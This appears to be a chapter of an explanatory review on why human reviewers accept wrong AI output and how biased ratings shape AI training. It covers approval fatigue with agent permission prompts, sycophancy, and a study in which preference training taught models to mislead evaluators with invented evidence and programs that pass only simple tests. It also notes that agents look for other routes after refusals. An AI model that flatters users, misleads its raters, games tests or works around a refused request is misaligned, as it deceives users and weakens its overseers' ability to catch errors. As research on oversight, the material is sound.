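The classic experiments reveal little about differences between people, because they measure bias only as a difference between groups. Each participant in the wheel-of-fortune study saw one number, and each participant in the engineer study was given one base rate. The published medians of 25 and 45 in the wheel study could arise if everyone shifted by 20 points, or if half the participants shifted a great deal and the rest ignored the wheel. Such an experiment can therefore establish beyond reasonable doubt that anchoring is real without showing that any given person is subject to it. The selection task is more informative about individuals because it has a right answer, which some participants reach even in the abstract version. It doesn't show whether people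 who avoid one bias also avoid the others, which bears on how far intelligence protects anyone. Many people are also readier to see bias in others than in themselves, so it would be unwise to rely on reviewers' own judgement that they are exceptions.

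## Why human reviewers accept wrong AI output

A reviewer usually sees an AI system's answer before forming her own. She reads it, looks for reasons to believe or doubt it, and then approves or rejects it. Anchoring, automation bias and confirmation bias can all push her towards approval at different points in this process. But some of what looks like bias is a sensible response to a system that is usually right.

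### From reading an answer to approving it

Recchia and colleagues asked people which of two sentences in Lojban, a constructed language, better translates "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry". The sentences are identical except that the first has *klaku* where the second has *krixa*. GPT-4 picked the first, explaining that both sentences open with words meaning "At the funeral, I", and that *klaku* means cry whereas *krixa* means scream.

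A reader who knows no Lojban has no view of her own on a Lojban question, so she starts from GPT-4's answer. She should give that answer weight, because GPT-4 is usually right. But anchoring keeps her too close to it whatever she learns afterwards, and would do so even if a person had given the answer.

Automation bias also leads reviewers to give an answer more weight because it came from a machine. People with this bias follow wrong advice and overlook problems when the machine raises no alarm. A 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera found that the bias affects people doing a single task as well as people doing several, and that it gets worse as mental load increases.

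Next, the reader checks the explanation. Confirmation bias affects which claims she looks up and what she concludes from them. Suppose she finds that the opening words do mean "At the funeral, I". GPT-4 was right about that, but both translations open that way, so this doesn't help her decide which is better. For that, she needs the meanings of *klaku* and *krixa*. Wrong explanations also contain plenty of true statements, and a reader who counts each one as support will grow more confident in a wrong answer the longer she checks it.

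Then she decides. Approving often takes one click, while rejecting an answer means finding a better one or explaining what is wrong.

It's impossible to tell from a reviewer's verdict alone which bias produced it. Experimenters can test for automation bias by labelling the same advice as coming from a human or a machine, for anchoring by varying whether people answer before or after they see the advice, and for confirmation bias by recording what people look up.

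### Working with a model that is right 75% of the time

In Recchia and colleagues' first experiment, 192 people from an online platform each answered four questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban. Each question had two possible answers, and participants first gave a probability for each answer unaided. They then questioned GPT-3.5 however they liked and gave a final probability, spending about seven minutes per question. Participants were told that the model was usually but not always right. When asked directly, it answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly.

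Participants got 55% right on their own and 71% with the model, but they would have scored 75% by copying the model's direct answers.

The reviewers sometimes disagreed with the model, and they reached the right answer on 72 of the 192 questions that it got wrong. But their overall score of 71% means that they also went against the model on about 100 of the 576 questions that it got right, so they lost more correct answers than they gained by disagreeing.

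Not all 72 successes came from scrutiny. In 20, the model had switched to the right answer during the conversation. In 40, the participant got the model to contradict itself, or worked out the answer by probing it in several ways. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would probably fail with a model that was competently deceptive or whose mistaken beliefs were consistent.

Half the participants had to read two arguments by the model, one for each answer, before they questioned it, a procedure similar to a single round of debate. This made them less inclined to follow the model. On a typical question, they multiplied the odds they gave its answer by 2.9, while the other participants multiplied them by 5.0. They were also more accurate when the model was wrong, although Recchia and colleagues had not planned that comparison.

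The arguments produced no significant gain in overall accuracy, and they made participants' probabilities worse. The Brier score, which measures how far stated probabilities fall from the truth, was 0.376 for people who read the arguments and 0.329 for people who didn't (lower is better). Extra doubt hurts when the model is right, and this model was right three times as often as it was wrong. An organisation that judged the procedure by average performance would drop it, even though it helped with the errors that oversight is supposed to catch.

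Offering money made no detectable difference in this experiment, but the incentive was unusual. Some participants knew they would receive £6 if another AI system improved its accuracy on other questions by at least 10 percentage points by imitating their questioning, but nobody earned the money.

### Research that strengthens a wrong answer

In the second experiment, people had far more time and could consult outside sources. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom, who answered 48 questions over several weeks. For each question they gave a probability, read GPT-4's answer, gave a second probability, researched the question online for about 20 minutes without using AI, and gave a final probability. GPT-4 was again right 75% of the time.

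On average, research roughly doubled the odds that participants gave to the correct answer. But when GPT-4's answer was wrong, research also made them more confident in it. The same thing happened with a second wave of participants, who could earn $15 for each correct answer.

Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, and suggest that participants grew more confident whenever they found support for any of GPT-4's claims, as in the Lojban example. Another possible explanation is that the easiest evidence to find on the questions GPT-4 got wrong would mislead anyone. To tell the two explanations apart, a good number of people would have to research the same questions without seeing GPT-4's answer.

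Only ten people did so. They averaged 73%, almost the same as the 74% scored by those who saw GPT-4's answer and nothing else, but their scores varied much more. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 main participants, and two scored 50% and 58%, lower than nearly all of the main participants. Seeing the answer may pull people's scores towards the model's own accuracy, which would help weak researchers and hold back strong ones. Ten people are too few to establish this, but if it is true, the best overseers might do better without seeing the answer first.

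Half of the main participants also received questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. The questions didn't help, and in the first wave participants who had them did slightly worse (72% against 74%). Experts judged that only about 40% of the questions were likely to guide a non-expert's research productively. For the Lojban problem, one question was whether the opening words really mean "At the funeral, I".

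In the published version, Recchia and colleagues say that their null results apply only to the simple procedures and settings they tested, and reveal little about the promise of scalable oversight in general. The finding about confidence is more worrying, because organisations often respond to doubts about a review by asking for a longer one.

### Why an earlier experiment looked more promising

In 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues reported that people who chatted with a language model did better than either the model or people alone, both on exam questions from many subjects and on a reading comprehension test. Bowman's team suggested that cross-examining the model helped.

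Recchia and colleagues reexamined the data. If cross-examination was what helped, longer conversations should have produced more correct answers. But on the exam questions, participants sent more messages when they ended up wrong (an average of 5.6) than when they ended up right (4.5). A replication found the same pattern, with averages of 5.8 and 3.6. On the reading test, the length of the conversation made no difference.

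Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants answered the exam questions themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model. Suppose a person knows the answers to 20% of the questions for certain, and the model is right on 75% of those questions and 75% of the rest. The person then scores 20% + 0.8 × 75% = 80%, beating the model without evaluating its reasoning. If the model correctly answers every question the person knows, this advantage disappears.

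The lengths of the conversations cannot prove that people did this. Hard questions produce both long conversations and wrong answers, so cross-examination might have helped even though longer conversations ended in wrong answers more often. But the reanalysis shows that a team can outperform its AI system without being good at finding the system's mistakes. The reading comprehension result still needs another explanation. Perhaps people and models were good at different parts of the task.

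### When it is rational to defer

Deference means adopting the AI system's answer as one's own, whether or not that is justified. Reviewers who do it may be reasoning correctly.

If a model answers 75% of two-option questions correctly, a person answers 55% correctly, and their errors are independent, then the model is right and the person wrong on 0.75 × 0.45 = 33.75% of questions. The person is right and the model wrong on 0.25 × 0.55 = 13.75%. They disagree on 47.5% of questions, and the model is right in 71% of those disagreements. If the person knows only the two answers and these success rates, she maximises her accuracy by always deferring to the model, which raises her score to 75% but means she catches none of the model's errors.

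When the reviewer has specific evidence, such as a fact she has looked up, she can apply Bayes' rule as in the problem about engineers and lawyers. If $m$ is the probability that the model is right before she considers the evidence, the odds that it is right start at $m/(1-m)$. She should override the model only if the evidence is more than $m/(1-m)$ times as likely when the model is wrong as when it is right. This threshold is 3 at 75% accuracy and 99 at 99% accuracy. Her own disagreement is weak evidence because it is only 0.55/0.45, or about 1.2, times as likely when the model is wrong as when it is right. Even at 99% accuracy, running the program and watching it crash may be strong enough evidence to override the model, but a feeling that the code looks odd is not.

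The person has even more reason to defer to the model if the two tend to get the same questions wrong. For example, if both are wrong on 16.25% of questions, rather than the 11.25% that would be expected if their errors were independent, the model is right in 77% of their disagreements.

An organisation that rewards reviewers for accuracy therefore encourages them to defer, and this incentive grows as the system improves. But review has purposes other than choosing the most likely answer. If approving a bad action does 20 times as much harm as needlessly stopping a good one, the evidence needed to stop an action by a 99% reliable system falls from 99:1 to about 5:1. A reviewer who still demands 99:1 is using the wrong rule, even if she has no cognitive bias.

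### Cognitive surrender

Deference is harder to excuse on problems that people could check for themselves. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, studied this with seven trick problems like the bat-and-ball problem. They call adopting an AI system's output with minimal scrutiny "cognitive surrender". They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which people hand over a specific part of a task, such as a sum, but stay in charge of the reasoning.

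In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot. For each problem, the experimenters randomly set the chatbot to give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation. People working alone got 46% right. Those with the chatbot got 71% right when it was set to be accurate and 31% when it was set to be wrong. They consulted it on just over half the problems, and when they did, they followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones.

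The 80% overstates the chatbot's influence, because some people would have given the tempting answer anyway. Random assignment provides a better measure. Access to a chatbot that gave wrong answers lowered accuracy by 14 percentage points. People consulted it on 53% of those problems, so consulting it lowered accuracy by about 27 points, assuming that access did no harm when they didn't consult it.

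People with the chatbot also rated their confidence higher, at 77% compared with 65% for people working alone, though their accuracy across both kinds of problem was about 51%. Their confidence did not fall significantly as they received more wrong answers. In later experiments, time pressure and a combination of payment and feedback changed overall performance, but wrong answers from the chatbot still reduced accuracy.

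Shaw and Nave acknowledge that deferring to a system with a better record can be the best policy. Participants had some reason to trust a chatbot that is usually right outside the laboratory, and in the first experiment they had no indication that this one was rigged. But they could have checked its answers in seconds. For example, if the ball costs 10 cents, the bat costs $1.10 and the total is $1.20, not the $1.10 given in the problem. It's less clear that surrender differs from automation bias. Shaw and Nave say people who surrender stop deliberating, but answers and confidence ratings can't distinguish someone who thought about a problem and was persuaded from someone who didn't think about it.

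People who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to follow the chatbot's wrong answers, while people with more trust in AI were more likely to follow them. In Recchia and colleagues' first experiment, by contrast, numeracy scores correlated only weakly with accuracy, and cognitive reflection scores did not correlate significantly. A reviewer who never learned a rule of evidence law cannot work it out by thinking harder, as they could the answer to the bat-and-ball problem.

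### Distrust of algorithms

People also make the opposite error, called algorithm aversion, when they reject an algorithm's advice in favour of less accurate human judgement. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey (2015), who named the error, found in experiments that people who had watched a statistical model make forecasts were less willing to rely on it than people who had not, even when they had seen it beat a human forecaster. They seemed to lose confidence in the model faster than in a person who made similar mistakes.

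Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore (2019) found the reverse, that people gave advice more weight when they believed it came from an algorithm. The two results are compatible if people start out trusting algorithms but react strongly to the errors they see. Reviewers would then trust a system too much while its errors were hard to see, and too little after an obvious failure.

When a system is very accurate, even a low rate of distrust can make reviewers reject more right answers than wrong ones. Participants in Shaw and Nave's first experiment who consulted the chatbot rejected 7.3% of its right answers and 20.2% of its wrong ones. At those rates, reviewers of a system that was right 99% of the time would reject about 72 right answers and two wrong ones in every 1,000. Teaching people to be more suspicious of everything would make them reject even more right answers, so a useful reviewer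 needs to be suspicious of the wrong answers in particular.

Both errors help to explain the results of a meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues (2024), which Recchia and colleagues summarise. It covered 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination usually did worse than the AI system alone when the system was the better of the two, but usually beat both when people were better. Combining the two reduced performance on decision tasks and improved it on content creation tasks.

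That comparison is demanding, since an organisation may not know in advance whether the person or the system is better. It also reflects older technology, and the experiments from 2022 and 2023 alone showed no overall effect. But later experiments with language models have not reversed the finding about stronger systems. Recchia and colleagues' participants scored below the model in the first experiment and no higher than it in the second. In Shi and colleagues' comparison, panels with AI help missed more of the model's errors than unaided panels.

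### When errors are rare

The experiments above used models that were wrong on a quarter or half of the questions. A reviewer of a deployed system may see hundreds of acceptable actions for each bad one.

Suppose that 10 of 1,000 actions are bad, and that a reviewer catches 70% of the bad ones and wrongly flags 5% of the good ones. She catches 7 bad actions, misses 3, and raises about 50 false alarms, so only about one in eight of her flags is correct.

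From her point of view, flagging is usually a mistake. Each false alarm delays work and annoys colleagues, so she is likely to become less willing to flag. In a standard model from research on perception, each action seems more or less suspicious to her, and she flags those above some threshold. Under this model, if she raises the threshold until she flags only 1% of good actions, her false alarms fall from about 50 to 10, but she catches only about 4 of the 10 bad actions. She is still as good at telling good actions from bad, but she requires more evidence before she flags one.

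People miss objects more often when those objects are rare. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner (2005) had people search for tools in cluttered images resembling luggage scans. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Later work by Wolfe's group attributed most of the change to people needing more evidence before they reported a target, rather than to a reduced ability to see it. Radiologists also miss more cancers when they read mammograms during ordinary screening, where cancer is rare, than when they read them in a test set where it is common.

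Reading code or a list of commands differs from searching an image, so the exact percentages may not apply, but the incentive to raise the threshold still does. Because of that incentive, people who do well in a test with many errors may do much worse at work.

### How often people approve what AI agents ask to do

AI agents carry out tasks in many steps, such as editing files and running programs. Many need a person's permission before a risky step, so people have to review a large number of small requests. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from the AI developer Anthropic, describes how users of the company's programming agent develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying attention to what they approve.

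Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. This rate alone doesn't show that users are careless, because careful people with a good agent could have the same approval rate as careless people with a mediocre one. If 1% of requests are bad, a perfect reviewer approves 99%, and the reviewer in the example above approves 94%. Anthropic also notes that most requests are probably for safe, routine commands.

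Planting dangerous commands and counting how many of them people catch gives better evidence. Anthropic ran such a test, according to a post on the blog Hyrax. Testers caught the dangerous command in 143 of 1,053 cases, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier caught 89%, and its performance did not decline. Anthropic used these results to justify replacing most permission requests with the classifier, so independent researchers should repeat the test. Still, one would expect the drop during a session if people get used to approving requests.

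Hyrax also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes before it starts work, and infers that developers read plans carefully but approve individual requests by reflex. That is plausible, though people may also reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, not because they found an error. Either way, people can approve most small steps and still make decisions about the work as a whole.

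Surveys of developers support the idea that people review some things carefully and others hardly at all. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) found that 61% of respondents who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among developers who knew of at least one incident or worrying practice, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The paper points out that heavy users may both hear about more incidents and approve more actions, so the difference doesn't mean that awareness makes people careless, but it does suggest that warnings are not enough.

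It is harder to establish whether people become less careful over months. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) examined reviews of code changes written by AI agents and found that approval rates rose by 9.1 percentage points for the agent Copilot and 3.8 for Devin, but changed little for two others. Among people who reviewed several agents, approval rates tended to rise for most of those agents at once, which the paper interprets as consistent with a change in the reviewers. But the rates would also rise this way if all the agents were improving. Without an independent measure of code quality, nobody can say how much of the increase came from mistaken approvals.

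In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), people who use agents described clicking through familiar requests and skipping review when they were short of time. The study concludes that repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue instead of growing trust, so an agent that relies on past approvals may misjudge what its user wants. Refusing a request may not stop the agent either, because agents typically look for another way to do the task.

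Some of these failures have little to do with bias. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents that work with users' files, and found that inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had set the agent to proceed without asking. In 31, the request did not tell the user enough to make an informed decision (some reports involved both). For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the script may contain any commands. Even an unbiased person who saw only the script's name could not tell whether it was safe.

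### Loss of skill

Using AI may also change what the reviewer knows. In 1983 the engineering psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called it an irony of automation that operators of an automated plant get little practice at running it, yet must take over when something unusual happens, which is when they need the most skill. Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi apply this to AI agents in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, and argue that overseeing agents weakens the abilities that oversight needs.

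Their position paper draws on other people's evidence, including developers' accounts of losing touch with the code they review. It describes experienced developers who assume that an agent will follow its plan and that code is correct if it passes its tests. These shortcuts save time, but they also deprive the developers of the practice they need to stay able to judge the code directly.

Medicine provides more direct evidence. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors in Poland who had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, doctors found at least one potentially precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before they started using AI and in 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two periods and did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, so changes in patients or workload could explain part of the fall.

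Students show a related effect. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) found that generative AI reduced both the time students spent on maths problems and how much they retained. It attributes this to cognitive surrender, and notes that calculators and search engines did not cause the same decline. Failing to learn something differs from forgetting it, but the result matters for future reviewers, who may have to check work they never learned to do.

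Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi respond to the objection that people will adapt to AI agents as they did to search engines. They point out that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise while they are under way. This difference makes the reviewer's job harder, but it doesn't show how much skill people will lose. Measuring that would require testing the same reviewers over time on the same kinds of planted errors, with and without regular unaided practice.

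If reviewers' skills do decline, deferring to the system becomes more rational. A reviewer whose unaided accuracy falls from 70% to 55% has less reason to trust her own judgment when she disagrees with the system. She will sensibly override it less often, and so get even less practice at working out the answer herself.

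## How biased human ratings shape what an AI system learns

A rater's mistake during preference training can spread much further than a reviewer's mistaken approval of a single answer, because the developer uses the rater's choice to change how the AI system answers everyone.

### From a rater's choice to the system's behaviour

Suppose a rater compares two answers, A and B, to the same question. Her impression of each depends on its quality, on surface features such as length or a confident tone, and on chance. Under a standard assumption about the chance part, the probability that she prefers A is

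$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B)=\sigma(\beta\,\Delta q+w\,\Delta s),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $\Delta q$ is A's quality minus B's, and $\Delta s$ is A's surface appeal minus B's. The weight $\beta$ measures how strongly quality affects the rater's choice, and $w$ measures how strongly surface appeal does. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability, and turns 0 into 50%. If $w$ is zero, the rater still makes random mistakes, but she prefers the better answer more often than not.

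If $\beta$ and $w$ are both 1, and answer A is worse than answer B by 0.5 but ahead on surface appeal by 1, the sum is −0.5 + 1 = 0.5. Since $\sigma(0.5)$ is about 0.62, raters prefer the worse answer about 62% of the time.

As with any bias that raters share, collecting more ratings only measures this mistake more precisely, and taking a majority vote makes it more frequent. One rater picks the worse answer 62% of the time, but the majority of a panel of 101 would pick it about 99% of the time.

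The developer then fits a reward model, which scores answers so that the differences between scores predict the raters' choices. The best-fitting score is $\beta q + ws$, which is 0.5 higher for A than for B. Checking the reward model against more of the raters' choices would reveal nothing wrong, because it predicts them as well as any model could.

Finally, the developer trains the AI system to produce answers that score highly, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. A simpler method with a similar effect is to generate $N$ answers and keep the one with the highest score. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) uses $N$ as a measure of how strongly the developer is optimising for the score.

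The harm from a biased score depends on how quality and surface appeal are correlated in the system's answers. Suppose the two are unrelated and each follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Keeping the best of 16 answers by quality alone raises quality by 1.77 on average. Keeping the best by the biased score raises it by 1.25, because that score also rewards surface appeal. The system still improves in this case, but by less than it would without the bias.

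If the two have a correlation of $\rho$, selecting on the score raises average quality when $\beta + w\rho$ is positive and lowers it when negative. With $\beta = 1$, $w = 2$ and $\rho = -0.6$, the best-scoring of 16 answers is on average 0.22 worse than an answer picked at random, and choosing from more answers widens the gap. When a user holds a false belief, agreeing with her and being right are nearly opposites, so $\rho$ is close to −1 and selection lowers quality once $w$ is slightly larger than $\beta$. If raters cannot judge quality at all, $\beta$ is zero and selection lowers quality whenever the correlation is negative.

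### What raters reward by mistake

People can mistake surface features for quality. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, cite earlier findings that people approve flawed answers that are assertive or verbose. They also describe an experiment in which Prasann Singhal and colleagues (2023) trained a language model to score well with a reward model based on upvotes from the question-and-answer site StackExchange. The language model's answers became longer and worse.

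The mistake researchers have studied most is rewarding agreement. An AI system is sycophantic if it tells users what they want to hear when it should correct them. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) estimated how much agreement affects ratings, using 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two replies. GPT-4 labelled each pair on 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful or closer to the user's views. The researchers fitted a choice model like the one above, with a weight for each feature. The model correctly predicted 71.3% of choices it had not seen, about as many as a large reward model trained on the same data.

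Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors of which reply people preferred, though they also favored truthful replies. No single feature changed the probability that a reply was preferred by more than about 6 points. A shift from 50% to 56% corresponds to a $w$ of 0.24, much smaller than the 1 in the worked example. At that value, raters would have picked the worse answer 44% of the time, so on average they would still have preferred the better one. But an answer can be long, confident and agreeable at once, and the weights for those features are added together.

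Sharma and colleagues also tested 266 common misconceptions. Raters chose between a reply that corrected the misconception and explained the error, and a persuasive reply that agreed with it. They usually preferred the correction, but less often when the misconception was harder to spot. The reward model used to train the AI system Claude 2 scored the agreeable reply higher for 45% of the hardest misconceptions. The raters had not stated the misconceptions themselves and could not look anything up, so ignorance explains their errors better than a wish to be agreed with. In the choice model, ignorance lowers $\beta$ and leaves surface features with more influence.

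Choosing whichever of several replies Claude 2's reward model scored highest reduced two kinds of sycophancy, while full training against that model increased some kinds. The system was already sycophantic before this training, so human ratings cannot be the only cause.

### Sycophancy measured since 2025

The AI assistants that Sharma and colleagues tested in 2023 readily gave in when users questioned their answers. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions when the user asked whether it was sure. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model too flattering. Later research has tried to distinguish such failures from justified agreement with users.

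Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, count agreement as sycophantic only when the context calls for correction, qualification or resistance. An AI grader makes this judgement, and matched human verdicts on about 92% of test items. They applied the grader to HH-RLHF and two other sets of ratings: Chatbot Arena, which collects votes from people comparing replies to their own prompts, and Community Alignment, which collects choices from annotators in five countries.

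The table shows how much more often the preferred reply was the more agreeable one than the less agreeable one, in percentage points.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claim | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral or interpersonal claim | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claim | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

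Many pairs of replies were equally agreeable. Among the rest, raters preferred the more agreeable reply about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% in Community Alignment. Some of that preference is justified, because a reply should agree with a valid claim. But Chatbot Arena voters favoured agreement even more when a moral or interpersonal claim was invalid, while Community Alignment's annotators slightly preferred the less agreeable reply in those cases. The three datasets differ in their participants, questions and instructions, so it is unclear which difference matters most. Still, the contrast is evidence against a fixed preference for flattery among human raters.

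Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the results weaken the simple explanation that models learn to flatter from human ratings. They also point out that a system could learn too broad a lesson from sound ratings. If most users in the data are right, raters will correctly reward agreement, and the system may learn to agree with everyone. Adding careful raters would not fix this, but adding more examples of mistaken users might. The researchers did not train models on the three datasets, so the comparison shows what the ratings reward but not how much of it a system would learn.

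In the same study, 14 models received messages designed to invite misplaced agreement, and their rates of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.2% to 48%. The models differ in many ways besides the ratings used to train them, but the low end of the range shows that a developer can produce a model that rarely fails this test. When the message came straight after a paragraph describing the user, the rate rose in every model, by an average of 7 percentage points. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A description of a different person had little effect. The users were synthetic, so the figures do not estimate how often real users receive such answers.

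Developers can also cause sycophancy even when raters make no errors. Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite Lujain Ibrahim, Franziska Hafner and Luc Rocher (2026), who found that training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic. Replacing human raters with AI judges does not necessarily help, because the judges' instructions can lead them to reward agreement too.

### Whether training makes wrong answers more convincing

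Sycophancy harms the user who receives a bad answer, but preference training would threaten oversight more directly if it made wrong answers harder to detect. Wen and colleagues tested whether it does by asking people to judge a system's work from before and after training, without telling them which was which.

In the reading task, the system chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it with a reward model based either on people's judgements of similar arguments or on Chatbot Arena votes. Thirty-five evaluators then had three minutes to decide which answer was right, with the passage in front of them.

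In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run tests on it. The researchers had too few human ratings to fit a reward model for this task, so they rewarded the system for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. This imitated people in a pilot study, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

| | Reading (reward from judged arguments) | Reading (reward from Chatbot Arena) | Programming |
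|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training barely changed how often the system was right. In the first column, evaluators made more errors after training than they would have by tossing a coin. Lack of effort does not explain these errors. Evaluators used the full three minutes in the reading task both before and after training, and they spent slightly longer on programs from the trained system.

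The trained system invented more plausible evidence and contradicted itself less. Its faulty programs were harder to read, so the students relied more on their own simple tests, which the programs often passed. One program passed all four of a student's tests but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests.

Other researchers have since found serious problems with the experiment. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the code for the reading task and found that the system received only the beginning of each passage during training. According to GPT-4o, 86 to 88% of the shortened passages lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward models received none of the passage. The system could therefore rarely work out the right answer, and the reward models had no good way to recognise it. In the choice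 model's terms, $\beta$ was close to zero, so the system could learn little except how to make its answers sound right.

Chandna and colleagues repeated the Chatbot Arena version with full passages, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, but had hardly changed in the original. The full passages made a large difference, since accuracy stayed near chance when they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes. They did not repeat the study with human evaluators, so they cannot say whether the remaining wrong answers became more convincing. They also found that the code cut off roughly 30% of the programming problems, but they did not rerun that task.

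Wen's team told Chandna and colleagues that the limited information was part of the design, because human judges in earlier work did not see the whole story either. Chandna and colleagues reply that those judges had other ways to check an argument. The restriction greatly affects what the results mean, but the published paper does not mention it.

The experiment is therefore poor evidence of how often ordinary preference training misleads people, but it helps show what happens when a reward cannot track correctness. The same problem could arise if a system's work became too difficult for its raters to judge. Chandna and colleagues do not dispute that optimising for human feedback can create an incentive to mislead, and they say this has already happened in products trained on feedback from users rather than paid annotators. A better test would give the system and the reward model all the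 relevant information, then vary how much the raters could check.

### Inferring what people want from biased choices

If ratings mix what people want with their mistakes, a developer might try to separate the two and train the system only on what people want. Inverse reinforcement learning similarly infers a person's goals from her behaviour. It often assumes that people make only random errors, which corresponds to setting $w$ to zero. Under that assumption, someone who keeps choosing the longer answer by mistake appears to value length.

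Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that more data alone would not solve this problem. They describe a person by a reward function $R$, which represents what she wants, and a planner $p$, which turns her wants into actions and includes all her biases. Her behaviour is $p(R)$. If a rater always picks the longer answer, for example, three different explanations predict the same choices. She might want long answers and choose well, want accurate answers but mistake length for accuracy, or want short answers and get every choice wrong.

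For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would turn that reward function into that behaviour. A planner that produces the observed behaviour whatever the person wants is enough to prove this. Watching the person for longer does not help identify their reward function, because the result holds even if the observer already knows what they would do in every situation.

Scientists usually choose between explanations that fit equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and argue that this does not solve the problem:

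1. Any explanation of a person's behaviour contains enough information to reproduce that behaviour. It therefore cannot be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour itself.
2. A few extra instructions turn a description of the behaviour into a useless explanation, such as that she wants to do exactly what she does and does it perfectly. Useless explanations are therefore among the shortest.
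3. The explanation we would accept has to specify her biases in detail. It might have to say, for instance, why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. That makes it longer.

An explanation of a person's behavior can also be reversed with almost no added complexity. A person who wants $R$ and pursues it fairly well behaves identically to one who wants the opposite of $R$ and is bad at getting it in just the right way.

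The first two steps follow if the programming language is reasonable, meaning it can express a few basic operations briefly. The third is a conjecture that Armstrong and Mindermann support with informal arguments. If the conjecture were false, the explanation we want might be about as simple as the useless ones, but simplicity would still give no strong reason to choose it over its mirror image.

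They conclude that an observer cannot learn what people want from their behaviour alone. The observer also needs normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as a mistake, which behaviour does not supply. People make such assumptions all the time, and often agree about when someone is being irrational. The result still allows an observer to learn what people want by combining their behaviour with other knowledge.

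#### Assuming a structure for the bias

A model can allow for particular biases. Suppose someone sets an alarm for six every night, then turns it off every morning and goes back to sleep. A model that includes a tendency to give too much weight to the immediate future can infer both that this person wants to get up early and that they have this bias. Armstrong and Mindermann cite 2015 work by Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman, who inferred preferences and biases of this kind together. The approach works only if the model includes the right biases.

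#### Using tasks with known answers

Researchers can also measure a bias where they already know the right answer. They could show raters two answers of equal quality that differ by 1 in surface appeal. If 73% preferred the more appealing answer, $w$ in the choice model would be 1, and the developer could subtract $w$ times each answer's surface appeal from its reward. In the earlier example, the corrected reward model would give the worse answer a 38% chance of winning instead of 62%.

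This assumes that raters have the same bias on questions without known answers. Suppose $w$ is 1 on questions the developer can check but 2 on harder ones. Subtracting 1 then leaves a bias of 1, and the corrected reward favours the worse answer 62% of the time, as the uncorrected one did before. In the results on misconceptions, raters did worse as the questions got harder, which is a reason to doubt that one correction would work everywhere.

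#### Using other evidence

How a person reaches a decision can reveal goals and beliefs that the choice alone does not. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who calls instead of folding. She may want to win money and believe, based on the cards, that she is ahead. Or she may want to flatter her opponent by losing and believe, based on his confidence, that he is ahead. An observer who saw her decision procedure and interpreted its parts correctly could tell which explanation was right.

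Asking people for reasons is a more practical way to get such evidence. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* suggests that asking which option someone prefers in light of a particular argument may produce better answers than asking only which option they prefer. People's accounts of their reasons can also be biased. Armstrong and Mindermann note that even the order of questions affects how people assess their own values.

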